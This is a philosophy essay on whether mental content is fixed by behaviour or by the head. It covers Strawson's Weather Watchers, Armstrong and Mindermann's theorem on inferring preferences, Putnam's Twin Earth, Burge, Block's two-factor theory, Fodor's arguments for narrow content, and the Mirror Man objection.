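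The spreadsheet system's only record of the past is the number of the open sheet. It has no separate parts corresponding to the belief that there is milk in the fridge and the wish for tea, so the two cannot combine to send anybody to the kitchen. The system therefore has no beliefs if beliefs are separate states that interact to cause behaviour, but it does have them if a belief is a pattern in what someone would do. The example depends on applying one of these conceptions, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who firmly holds the other.

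### Thinkers with nothing to act with

Block and Peacocke describe dispositions without thoughts, and Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the reverse. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They have sensations, beliefs and emotions, and they care a great deal about the weather. One of them may long for the sun to come out, but they have no means of acting and are not disposed to behave in any way.

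Strawson was arguing against the idea that to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this action-based theory of desire as the most widely held. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson's story succeeds against it. But the story doesn't count against every dispositional theory. Owens (2014), for example, also counts dispositions to think and feel, and the Watchers could have many of those.

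A defender of the action-based theory might say that a Watcher would act if it had a body. Strawson rejects this reply because he holds that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan (2007) supports him in *Whimsical Desires*. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals in his body would also applaud if someone organised it into a person like him, but nobody would say the heap is now disposed to applaud.

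Milligan's own, less exotic example is a man who hopes that his friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet is right. The man has no interest in the planet and knows he can't make the theory true, but he hopes for his friend's sake. Milligan thinks such a hope need not come with any disposition to act. That may be so if acting means trying to bring about what one hopes for. But the man would presumably tell his friend about the hope if asked, so an observer could discover it without inspecting his brain.

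The Watchers' hopes are much better hidden. Suppose that one longs for sun and its neighbour longs for rain. Their behavioural dispositions are the same, because neither has any. It makes sense to ask what two paralysed people would each do with working muscles, because their nerves already run to particular muscles. A Watcher has no such nerves, so a surgeon who fitted it with an arm would have to decide which inner state should move the arm which way. Depending on the wiring, the Watcher who longs for sun would point at a picture of the sun or a picture of rain. What it would do with an arm could therefore settle what it wants only if the surgeon chose the wiring already knowing what it wants.

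This makes the Watchers a harder case than paralysed people for anyone who wants to tie thought to behaviour. But Strawson stipulates that they have desires. Someone who thinks a desire must be connected to action will say that Strawson has described creatures with sensations and moods, and that there is no fact about which weather they want.

### From having a mind to having a particular thought

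If Block and Peacocke are right, a person can believe that there is milk in the fridge while a lookup machine with the same dispositions believes nothing. Block concludes that mental facts do not supervene on behaviour. But a behaviourist can retreat to the narrower claim that, among subjects who do think, dispositions and surroundings determine what they think.

The retreat may be legitimate. A banknote is genuine because the right authority issued it, not because of its design, which a perfect forgery would share. But if a note is genuine, the number printed on it determines its value. Similarly, internal organisation might determine whether a subject has beliefs at all, while its dispositions determine which beliefs it has.

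One way to challenge the narrower claim is to imagine a thinker who uses a small lookup table. Block mentions a man with a photographic memory who could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation by memorising strings that a team of brilliant philosophers wrote for him. He has a mind of his own, but the thoughts he voices are not his. The example can be extended so that memorised strings govern everything he would ever say or do about free will. A philosopher with the same dispositions has beliefs about free will, while the memoriser seems to have none, so the two seem to differ in what they think even though both are thinkers.

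The enlargement may undermine the example, however. What people say about free will depends on what they believe about punishment, physics and their own past. To match the philosopher in every situation, the memoriser's table would have to respond to changes in all these beliefs and affect them in turn. The more closely it did so, the harder it would be to deny that he held the philosopher's beliefs about free will. Even if he does lack them, the example gives us one man with beliefs and another without them, rather than two people who would do all the same things while one wants tea and the other wants coffee.

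### One pattern of choices, many sets of wants

A result about inferring what people want comes closer to providing such a pair. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a computer program infers people's preferences from their behaviour. The usual versions assume that people mostly choose what best satisfies their preferences. But people make systematic mistakes, so the program has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it at once.

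Armstrong and Mindermann represent what someone would do in every situation by a policy, π, and what the person wants by a reward function, R, which assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The observer in their model already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing more to learn from watching.

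Suppose the only choice Nora ever faces is between tea and coffee, and she is either rested or tired when she makes it. She takes tea when rested and coffee when tired. Each row of this table fits everything she does.

| What Nora wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea every morning | Picks what she wants when rested, but slips when tired |
| Coffee every morning | Picks what she doesn't want when rested, but gets it right when tired |
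| Tea when rested, coffee when tired | Always picks what she wants most |
| Coffee when rested, tea when tired | Always picks what she wants least |
| Neither drink more than the other | Takes tea when rested and coffee when tired, whatever she wants |

The row in which Nora wants tea every morning is the exact opposite of the row in which she wants coffee every morning. Any interpretation can be reversed by changing the sign of every reward and using a planner that treats each reward as if it had the opposite sign. Armstrong and Mindermann define this reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the original. For example, a rested Nora chooses tea if its reward is 1, coffee's is 0 and she picks the higher number. She also chooses tea if its reward is −1, coffee's is still 0 and she picks the lower number.

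Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that policy. Asking Nora what she likes does not help, because her answers are also things she does, so a complete policy includes them. If she says that she prefers tea, an interpreter who thinks she always does what she least wants will conclude that she wanted to say something else.

Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which drink Nora prefers. But swapping her preferences matters, because a friend who accepted the reversed interpretation and wanted to please her would bring her the wrong drink every time.

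Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest interpretation, as scientists often do with theories that fit the same data, does not help here. They measure an interpretation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function gives back the policy. A pair in which the person wants nothing adds only a reward of zero to the policy, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. So are the pair in which she always does what she most wants and the pair in which she always does what she least wants.

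A sensible interpretation of a real person is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can shift what people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally, but they prove that a sensible interpretation and its reversal are about equally simple, since a pair of minus signs turns either into the other. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which a favoured interpretation was a single symbol. Taking the program's running time into account does not remove the problem.

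People nevertheless constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that nobody could learn them from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity plays a very similar role in radical interpretation.

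The theorem shows that a person's policy does not pick out the sensible interpretation of them, even when combined with a preference for simplicity. If anything does, it must be something else, and the organisation of the brain is an obvious candidate. But the theorem does not establish that two people with the same policy could want different things. An interpretivist can say that an ideal interpreter would give both of them the same, sensible interpretation, so their wants would match. A follower of Quine can say that none of the interpretations is uniquely correct.

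### Would Nora's brain break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in an appendix. Alice holds a full house, and only the two missing tens would give Bob a better hand. He has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

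If Alice's brain estimated her chance of winning from the cards and she called when the estimate was above one half, we would say she wanted the money. If it estimated the chance from Bob's manner and she called when the estimate was below one half, we would say she wanted him to win. So facts about her brain's processing could reveal which desire she had when her call alone does not. But the two Alices would behave differently in other hands. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, we could in practice find out which desire she had by watching what she did when she knew Bob's cards.

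To find a difference that no behaviour would reveal, we need to compare Nora with a second person, Vera, who would act as Nora does in every situation. In Nora's brain, some state ranks tea above coffee every morning, but tiredness disrupts the step from ranking the drinks to reaching for a jar. In Vera's brain, tiredness reverses the ranking, and the step to reaching still works. It is natural to say that when Nora is tired she wants tea and picks up the wrong jar, and that when Vera is tired she wants coffee. If so, the two women have all the same behavioural dispositions but want different things, as the strong thesis requires.

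It is hard to keep their behaviour the same outside the kitchen. If Nora would say "I meant to make tea" when she noticed her mistake, Vera must say it too, and must pour the coffee away if Nora would. Vera's brain needs extra machinery to produce these reactions, and with enough of it, one might doubt that the ranking that guided her hand was really what she wanted. Real people with such different brains would almost certainly behave differently in some situation. But the story still seems logically possible, and it supports the strong thesis better than the lookup machine does because both women have minds.

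Facts about the brain could also count against the interpretation that Nora has no preference. That interpretation fits something like Block's machine, which goes straight from situation to response. It would no longer seem to fit Nora if an investigator found a state in her brain that ranked the drinks and guided her choice.

The reversed interpretation is harder to exclude. Suppose the investigator finds that when Nora is rested, her brain assigns 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, and she chooses the drink with the larger number. The numbers might measure how much she wants each drink, in which case she picks the one she wants more. They might equally measure how much she wants to avoid each drink, in which case she picks the one she wants less. The mechanism is the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in a computer program, a programmer's labels, such as "value" or "cost",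 help only if they mean what they appear to mean. Neurons don't have labels. The investigator could trace what else the numbers affect, such as whether Nora is pleased or disappointed when the tea arrives, but she would then have to identify which brain state was pleasure and which was disappointment.

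## What is narrow content, and what did Block and Fodor argue about it?

To tell whether a number in Nora's brain measures wanting or avoidance, an investigator would have to trace what else the number affects. Block took a similar view of thoughts in general. He thought that a brain state's connections to other brain states, the senses and the muscles partly determine which thought it is. Fodor agreed for a time that thoughts have a kind of content that lies wholly in the head, though he explained it differently. Both were responding to two thought experiments from the 1970s, which seem to show that ordinary content depends partly on things outside the head.

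### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that matches ours molecule for molecule, except that wherever Earth has water (H2O), Twin Earth has a different compound he called XYZ. Like water, XYZ is colourless and odourless, falls as rain and fills the lakes. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows this chemistry. A man on Earth called Oscar has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, and both say "Water is wet".

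Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his twin's refers to XYZ. People in 1750 used "water" for a natural kind, a substance whose samples share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. On Earth that nature was already H2O, although nobody knew it. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or talked about H2O, so it is hard to see how his word could refer to it. (Human bodies are mostly water, so strictly the two men could not be duplicates, but Putnam had other examples without this flaw, including one in which aluminium and molybdenum change places.) Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Other philosophers extended the point from words to thoughts, arguing that Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar has no beliefs about water.

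Tyler Burge reached a similar conclusion in 1979 by varying the community instead of the chemistry. A man who doesn't know that arthritis affects only the joints falsely believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge then supposes that the same man, unchanged inside, lives among people who use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. In that community he would believe he had a rheumatoid ailment in his thigh, which could be true. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word, whose exact meaning he leaves to experts. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, so his conclusion is not limited to things with a hidden chemistry.

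According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have responded in three ways. Burge and Robert Stalnaker hold that nearly all content is wide and doubt that narrow content is useful. Gabriel Segal denies that the examples show any content to be wide. He points out that people reason with concepts such as ghost and phlogiston, although there are no ghosts or phlogiston to help fix what those concepts mean. He also finds it odd to say that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has the concept of arthritis. Block and the Fodor of the 1980s took a middle position, accepting that ordinary content is often wide but arguing that thoughts also have narrow content.

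### What the twins share

Narrow content, which depends on the thinker's intrinsic properties alone, is something that Oscar and his twin would have to share.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives a reason to want a notion of narrow content. He imagines standing in front of a swimming pool with his trousers on fire. He thinks that water puts out fires, so he jumps in. On Twin Earth, his duplicate jumps into a pool of XYZ. If thoughts had only wide contents, the two jumps would have different explanations, one about water and the other about XYZ, yet both men seem to jump for the same reason.

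Two thoughts can also have the same wide content but different narrow contents. Suppose Block is so confused that he thinks he is Napoleon. He might believe that Ned Block is in danger of being run over, yet stay where he is. If he believed "I am in danger of being run over", he would leap aside. Both beliefs are about the same man being in the same danger, so they have the same wide content. To predict whether he will leap, we need to know how he represents the man in danger.

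### Block's two factors

Block proposed that meaning has two components. One is a relation to the world, which determines what a thought refers to and under what conditions it is true. The other is conceptual role, the part a representation plays in inference, decision-making and linking perception to action. He identified narrow content with conceptual role. By his own account, he was offering more a framework for a theory than a theory, and advertising it so that others would work on it.

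The framework assumes something like the language of thought, with inner representations whose parts combine somewhat as words do. Block treated this as an empirical bet. One of his reasons was the number of thoughts a person could have. He considered just thoughts of the form *n* × *m* = *q*, where *n* and *m* have twelve digits and *q* has about twice as many. He estimated that the number of these thoughts has about forty-six digits, whereas the number of seconds since the beginning of time has about eighteen. A person could think any one of these equations, though nobody would believe most of them, and Block could not see how this was possible without a system that recombines parts.

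His simplest example of a conceptual role is an inner symbol for "if ... then", which he writes as an arrow. Suppose that someone's brain contains the sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL, where the capitals mark an inner sentence. The arrow means "if ... then" if, other things being equal, the whole sentence has effects like these:

- Together with FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
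- Together with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to prevent FELIX IS A CAT and to produce FELIX IS NOT A CAT.
- Together with the question IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?, it tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT.

Any other brain state with these effects would mean the same as the arrow, whatever its physical form. This is quite convincing for a logical word like "if", since understanding it seems to involve little more than reasoning with it properly, but it is a much bolder claim about a word like "cat".

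A brain state's conceptual role includes only the causal relations involved in inference, decision and the like, which leaves out most of what the state does. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which covers whatever affects human dining or results from it. Herring may also amuse penguins, but that is not part of their culinary role.

Block's narrow factor also stops at the skin. Gilbert Harman, who had helped to revive this kind of theory, let conceptual roles extend into the world, so that the role of the concept red includes the perception of red objects. He therefore needed only one factor. Block tests this with a traveller from Earth who lands in a body of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water". His perceptions and actions then involve XYZ, so his word seems to refer to XYZ and his message seems true. Harman agreed with Putnam that the message is false,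 so he had to say that the word's role depends on the substance the traveller normally uses it for. He also had to include in an ordinary person's role for "elm" the role the word plays in the minds of experts who can tell elms from beeches. Block thought that Harman was rebuilding a theory of reference inside conceptual role. The part of Harman's roles that lies inside the skin is Block's narrow factor, and the rest seems to be the referential factor.

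In Block's theory, the inner factor also settles what kind of connection to the world counts as reference. He borrows an example from Saul Kripke, in which Moses did none of the things in the Bible and was really an itinerant Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. People who consider this possibility conclude that Moses would not have done those things, not that there would have been no Moses. Block takes this to be a fact about how names function in our thinking, namely that we use a name for whoever has the right causal connection to our use of it, even if the descriptions we associate with it are false. Similarly, the function of the word "water" in thought settles what sort of relation fixes its reference, but not whether the substance it refers to is H2O or XYZ.

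### The tour bus

Block also argued that classifying people by wide content would fit badly with how psychologists explain differences between them. Psychologists often divide the variation in a trait among its causes, such as genes and environment. Block imagines a tour bus with half its passengers from Earth and half from Twin Earth. The Earthlings would rather drink water than petrol. The Twin Earthlings have no such preference, because they have no thoughts about water. Suppose the two groups don't differ in any relevant way in their genes, or in the stimulation that has reached their bodies over their lives. A psychologist who classified preferences by wide content would have to attribute much of the variation to a factor that had never affected a protein or synapse in any passenger, which Block describes as a kind of action at a distance.

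An opponent can deny that anything acts at a distance here. A woman whose husband drowns at sea becomes a widow at once, before the news affects her, and nobody finds this mysterious. Likewise, the planet where a passenger grew up might make her preference a preference for water without causing any change inside her. Still, the example makes it hard to see why a psychologist studying drinking would want to divide the passengers this way, since everyone on the bus would ask the driver to stop for what looked like the same drinks.

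### Which inferences count?

Block's "crucial question" was when two people's representations have the same conceptual role. Some differences plainly don't matter, such as how long someone takes to make an inference. Others are harder to judge. Suppose one person would infer DANGEROUS from TIGER and another would not. It seems natural to say they have the same concept and disagree about tigers. But if one of them would not infer ANIMAL from TIGER, it is less clear that they share the concept.

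Block thought that his theory could not limit a word's role to the inferences that follow from its definition and treat the rest as beliefs about the world. If the role of CAT includes only definitional inferences, and so leaves out the inference that a cat probably purrs, then CAT and DOG have the same role. A theory with undefined basic terms can distinguish them by adding that cats are feline and dogs are canine. Block's theory has no such terms, because FELINE would have to get its meaning from its own role.

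If every inference helps determine meaning, almost any change in what people believe alters what they mean. Philosophers call this holism. Suppose Nora learns that her neighbour's cat bites. She is now ready to infer something new from CAT, so she no longer means quite what she meant yesterday. Two people would hardly ever share a thought. This problem does not affect Oscar and his twin, whose inferences all match, but psychologists want to generalise about people who are not duplicates.

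Block suggested replacing the question of whether two meanings are the same with a measure of how similar they are along several dimensions. He modeled this on decision theory, which replaces the choice between believing and not believing with degrees of belief. But he had no such measure. He also left open whether a conceptual role includes the mistakes people actually make, such as the gambler's fallacy, or only the inferences they ought to make. Until someone resolves both issues, an investigator cannot use the theory to decide whether two ordinary people have thoughts with the same narrow content.

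### The fallacy of subtraction

Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that if you take the content of a thought and subtract its relation to the world and its social side, what remains still has meaning. Block agreed that there is such a fallacy, since subtracting colour from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. But he thought the dispute about narrow content was merely verbal. When one man hits another, he also does something that involves only his own body, such as moving his fist forward. Moving a fist is not a kind of hitting, but it is the hitter's contribution to it. In the same way, narrow content is the head's contribution to content. Block did not mind if readers preferred to call it a "narrow determinant of meaning".

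Fodor had raised a related objection to a similar theory by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. Fodor said that if the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were a procedure for finding a certain sentence in a certain library book, the question would not be about Napoleon. Block replied on Johnson-Laird's behalf that such procedures give only narrow meaning, and that the referential factor makes the question about Napoleon.

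Both replies are reasonable, but they involve a large concession. If a thought's content determines when it is true, then conceptual role alone is not content. An investigator who knew only the role of Oscar's thought would know how it works in his reasoning, but not which substance it is about.

### Fodor and the formality of thinking

Fodor came to narrow content from a theory of how thinking works. In *Methodological Solipsism*, Fodor (1980) treated mental processes as computations and argued that computations are formal, meaning that they depend on something like the shapes of symbols, not on what the symbols refer to or whether they are true. He called this the formality condition. If it holds, two of a person's beliefs can differ in content only if they involve representations that differ in form.

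Fodor illustrated the condition with a computer program by Terry Winograd. The program took requests to arrange blocks, reported where they were and discussed its plans more or less in English, but there were no blocks. The programmer had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if there were. Fodor described the machine as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He said that all its beliefs were false, though this made no difference to its computations.

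Fodor argued that if human thinking is also formal, psychologists who want to explain behaviour should set aside the relation between thoughts and the world. He called this policy methodological solipsism. It allows a psychology of believing but not of knowing, because people can know only what is true. Strictly speaking, it also rules out a psychology of seeing, because people can see only what is there.

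Twin Earth is a problem for this programme because the two Oscars have representations of the same form but thoughts with different ordinary contents. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991, Stich (2011) recalls using such cases in 1978 to argue against a science of belief. He had argued that psychologists should explain behaviour only by states that exact duplicates share. Duplicates need not share the state that people ordinarily call believing that water is wet, so on this view a scientific psychology should not mention it. Fodor thought that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". He hoped to prevent it by classifying beliefs according to a content that duplicates do share.

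### The argument from causal powers

Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) contains his best-known argument that thoughts must have narrow content. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. Mental states cause people's behaviour in virtue of their contents.
2. A thing's causal powers, meaning its capacities to produce effects, are intrinsic to it, so duplicates share them.
3. Wide content is not intrinsic, and duplicates can differ in it.
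4. So mental states must have another kind of content, which duplicates share.

The opening premise is part of commonsense psychology. We think Nora goes to the fridge because of what she believes is in it. Two arguments support the claim that duplicates share their causal powers. The first is that causes act locally, so surroundings can affect what a person does only by affecting the person's body. The second is that a fair comparison of two people's powers puts both of them in the same place. An astronaut on the Moon may easily lift a weight that someone on Earth can't move, but this does not make the astronaut stronger. Similarly, Twin Oscar gets XYZ when he turns on a tap and Oscar gets H2O, but in the same kitchen they would get the same thing.

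Burge replied that local causation is compatible with classifying states by their relations to other things. He imagined an organ that is just like a heart but has the function of pumping waste. Even if a surgeon could replace one with the other, it would be reasonable to count them as different kinds of organ, because they have different functions in their normal surroundings. Similarly, the same DNA sequence can have different hereditary effects at different places on a chromosome, although all the chemistry is local. Burge also argued that David Marr's theory of vision, a leading scientific theory, does not classify perceptual states in the narrow way Fodor required. Segal and Frances Egan dispute his reading of Marr.

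Burge's replies show that a respectable science can classify things by their relations, and Fodor accepted this. Being a planet is a relational property, since it involves orbiting a star, and he agreed that astronomers are right to use it. He therefore needed a reason to treat wide content differently.

### Water, planets and jade

He offered one in a 1991 paper, *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content*. There he conceded that the Oscars' behaviour differs in some respects even when they are compared in the same place. Wherever they are, Oscar is asking for water and his twin is asking for XYZ. Fodor had to explain why this difference does not reveal a difference in causal powers. Some relational properties, such as being a planet, plainly affect what a thing can do, while others, such as belonging to a universe in which a particular coin landed heads, do not.

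Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, sets out Fodor's test. When two causes differ in some property and their effects also differ in some property, the difference between the causes is a difference in causal power only if it has no conceptual connection with the difference between the effects. Oscar's thoughts about water lead him to drill for water, and his twin's thoughts about XYZ lead him to drill for XYZ. But the difference in their thoughts is conceptually connected to the difference in their drilling, because what someone is drilling for depends on what they have in mind. Wide content therefore fails the test. Fodor contrasted this with the possibility that thinking about topology gives people headaches. If it does, that is a fact about the world that nobody could discover by analysing the concepts.

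Stich objected that redescription made the test too easy to pass. Suppose water is George Bush's favourite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favourite drink lead to behaviour concerned with water, so under that description the difference between the Oscars would pass the test. Fodor added a clause to exclude such redescriptions. Christensen (1992), in *Causal powers and conceptual connections*, argued that Fodor had interpreted his own condition inconsistently and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he claimed.

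Baker objects with a counterexample. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She imagines another community in which a word that sounds the same covers only jadeite. A contestant in each community goes on a quiz show. The contestants are physical duplicates, and neither knows that there are two minerals. Each host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is, and each contestant replies, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the grand prize because her answer is correct, and her duplicate loses. Their beliefs differ only in wide content, and no analysis of concepts would reveal that a belief about jade wins prizes.

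Someone might defend Fodor by saying that the quiz shows made the difference, not the contestants' beliefs. If the contestants had changed places, the same sounds would still have won in the first studio and lost in the second. Baker replies that any way of comparing things across contexts that excludes wide content will exclude relational properties in general. For example, a duplicate of the Earth drifting alone in space is not a planet, but it would follow the Earth's path if someone put it in the Earth's place, so by this standard being a planet would make no difference to causal powers either. Baker does not claim that psychologists must use wide content, only that Fodor's metaphysical reasons against it fail. She is persuasive on that point, so which classification psychologists should use depends on which gives better explanations.

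### Content as a function

Apart from whether thoughts need a narrow content, Fodor had to say what it would be. His answer in *Psychosemantics*, which resembles an earlier proposal by Stephen White, was a function in the mathematical sense: a rule that pairs each input with one output. The inputs are contexts and the outputs are wide contents. Let *f* be the narrow content of the thought that each Oscar expresses by saying "Water is wet". Then

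*f*(Earth) = that H2O is wet

*f*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

Two thoughts have the same narrow content only if their functions give the same output for every context. The Oscars' functions must be the same, because if Twin Oscar had been in Oscar's context all along, his thoughts would have been about H2O too. A context includes the past, so if a rocket carried Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H2O in the morning and would probably mistake the liquid there for it.

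You can describe *f* as what remains of a wide content when you take away the conditions that anchor it to a particular context. This sounds like the subtraction Fodor had complained about in Block's work. Fodor warned against taking the description too literally and preferred to speak of functions.

A common complaint is that nobody can say what a narrow content is. The narrow content that Oscar and Twin Oscar share cannot be that water is wet, because Twin Oscar doesn't think that, and it cannot be that XYZ is wet, because Oscar doesn't. Fodor replied that one can at least refer to it by mentioning the sentence "Water is wet". Stich thought he could improve on this reply for Fodor, and introduced a bracket notation in which a belief has the narrow content [water is wet] if it has the wide content that water is wet, or if the corresponding belief of some exact duplicate does.

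The complaint that *f* has no truth conditions is more serious. If Lake Superior is full of XYZ and both Oscars think "Lake Superior is full of water", Twin Oscar is right and Oscar is wrong, though their thoughts have the same narrow content. Some philosophers have tried to solve this problem with an idea of Stalnaker's. They work out what the thought would be about in each context, and then whether it would be true in that same context. The table shows the results for the thought "That beaker contains water".

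| Substance in the thinker's lakes and rivers | Substance in the beaker | What the thought is about | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ | XYZ | XYZ | Yes |
| H2O | H2O | H2O | Yes |
| H2O | Sulphuric acid | H2O | No |

The final column gives a set of truth conditions that the Oscars share. Philosophers call it the diagonal proposition. It seems to capture how things are from the thinker's point of view, since neither man knows which context he is in.

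In 1999 Block and Stalnaker raised a difficulty for this repair. To extend the table to further contexts, we have to know which of them contain the same thought. If the thinker only needs to have the same inner symbols, whatever they mean, the table will include a context in which Oscar's inner sentence for "Water is wet" means that dogs have fur. The thought would then be true there because dogs are furry. If the symbols have to keep their wide content, the thought will be false on Twin Earth, and the twins will no longer share its truth conditions. If the symbols have to keep their narrow content, we have to know that content before we can work it out.

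David Chalmers avoids this difficulty by not requiring the thought to exist in the situations he considers. He asks what someone should conclude, by reasoning alone, if a situation turned out to be actual. If chemists announced that all our lakes had always contained XYZ, we should conclude that water is XYZ, and we would still think that the lakes contain water. Chalmers's method requires describing situations without words like "water", and some critics doubt that this is possible.

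### Stich's fat syntax

Stich thought the main problem with narrow content was that psychologists would have no use for it. If the mind is a computer, we can classify brain states by their causes and effects. Stich called this classification "fat syntax" when it includes causal links with stimuli and behaviour as well as with other brain states. Duplicates share both fat syntax and narrow content, but Stich argued that fat syntax draws finer distinctions than narrow content, and that psychologists need them.

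Stich's example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If someone she trusted told her that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it, and so would Stich if someone told him. Their beliefs have the same wide content, so by his account of the brackets they have the same narrow content. But many sights and sounds would cause Stich, but not Keller, to form this belief. A psychologist who put the two states in one category could not state laws about what causes them.

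This objection works only if any two beliefs with the same wide content also have the same narrow content. Kenneth Taylor replied that Fodor's functions need not meet this condition, because Keller's thought and Stich's might be about different things in some context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a clear case of this kind. Oscar and a modern chemist both believe that water is wet. For Twin Earth, Oscar's function gives XYZ as the subject of his belief, while the chemist's gives H2O, since his beliefs are explicitly about H2O. The two functions give the same subject for Earth but different subjects for Twin Earth, so narrow content can be finer-grained than Stich's brackets allow.

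Stich's alternative is close to Block's conceptual role, since both are patterns of causal relations, including links to stimuli and behaviour. Stich and Block disagree about whether such a pattern should be called content. Fodor joked in *Psychosemantics* that he was prepared to give Stich "everything except what he wants".

### Fodor changes his mind

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor gave up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology. He still held that thinking is computation, but he now took content to be information, which is a relation between the brain and the world. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) describes the book's central problem, which is to explain how processes that respond only to the form of symbols could keep track of such content.

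Twin Earth shows that two thoughts could have the same form but different wide content. But there is no XYZ, and anyone on Earth with Oscar's brain and history would be thinking about H2O. If form and wide content almost always go together in the actual world, psychologists can state their laws in terms of wide content, without narrow content, and use computation to explain how brains come to follow them. Fodor had already said in *Psychosemantics* that psychology's laws concern content while its mechanisms are computational.

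The change did not bring Fodor closer to Quine or Davidson, because content that consists in a relation between brain and world still need not show in behaviour. Brook and Stainton find a relational view harder to accept for thoughts than for words. They observe that people often don't know what a word means, but that it is not easy to think of ourselves as ignorant of the contents of our own thoughts.

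### Mirror Man

Other philosophers continued to defend narrow content. Cressida Gaukroger, for example, published a new version of the causal argument in 2017. The most sustained attack, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is *Narrow Content* (2018) by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. They accept that one can assign contents to thoughts so that duplicates always match, for instance by giving every thought the same content, but they argue that no such assignment is likely to be useful. To be useful, they say, an assignment must at least ensure that a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which the thought occurs, determines whether the thought is true.

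Suppose Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250". Varnsen is right, but his duplicate is in room 251. Their thoughts have the same narrow content and occur in the same world, so narrow content and world together do not determine whether a thought is true. The usual solution is to let truth also depend on who is thinking, and similar cases show that it depends on the time as well. A narrow content is then a function from a world, a person and a time to true or false. Diagonal propositions and the contents Chalmers describes can both take this form.

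Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne use the case of Mirror Man against this version. The left half of his brain is a mirror image of the right half, and each half is thinking "Kit is human". The thought in the left half refers to a person standing on his left, while the thought in the right half refers to a wax replica of that person on his right. The two thoughts are exactly alike in themselves and in their relations to everything else inside him, so they must have the same narrow content. They also occur in the same world, in the same thinker and at the same time, but only the thought about the person is true. Adding another item, such as location, leads to further counterexamples. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne think that the only additions that would solve the problem, such as the thought itself, lead to an extreme relativism about truth.

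Critics have responded to the Mirror Man example in several ways. Chalmers and Ethan Jerzak suggest that mirror images are not really duplicates, and Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that Mirror Man's hemispheres are in effect two thinkers. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that avoid these objections. Jerzak and Byrne defend a different approach, which assigns content to a person's whole view of the world instead of to single thoughts, though Byrne thinks this only makes things worse for narrow content. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have conceded that some of their objections to the approach are not decisive, and they have described a version that Mirror Man would not threaten. But Fodor argued that particular beliefs and desires cause behaviour in virtue of their contents, so anyone who adopts the approach has to explain how content belonging to a whole outlook can play that role.

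Chalmers also proposes relaxing the definition, so that content may depend on which thinker and which thought are involved as well as on what they are like. Duplicates could then differ in some of their contents, but he thinks the view would still be "internalist enough to be interesting". He sees some promise in the relativism too, since the truth of "the thinker of this very thought is human" depends on which thought it is. Jeff Speaks argues that a workable version of the relativism would turn into the relaxed view.

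The argument about Mirror Man doesn't refute Block's theory, because Block never claimed that conceptual role determines truth. The two thoughts about Kit have the same conceptual role but different referents, like the Oscars' thoughts about water, and the referential factor accounts for the difference. Still, as Block conceded in 1986, conceptual role helps to determine content but may not itself be a kind of content.

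## If some content is in the head, must one look in the head to find it?

Even if a thought has a narrow content or a conceptual role that lies wholly inside the thinker, it does not follow that an investigator must inspect the brain to find it. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded, and an exact duplicate of it would be just as fragile. Yet we can find out that the glass is fragile by dropping it, without using a microscope.

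Exact duplicates share behavioural dispositions, just as they share fragility. If the contents of Nora's thoughts depended only on her dispositions, they would be narrow, but an investigator could in principle discover them all by watching and questioning her.

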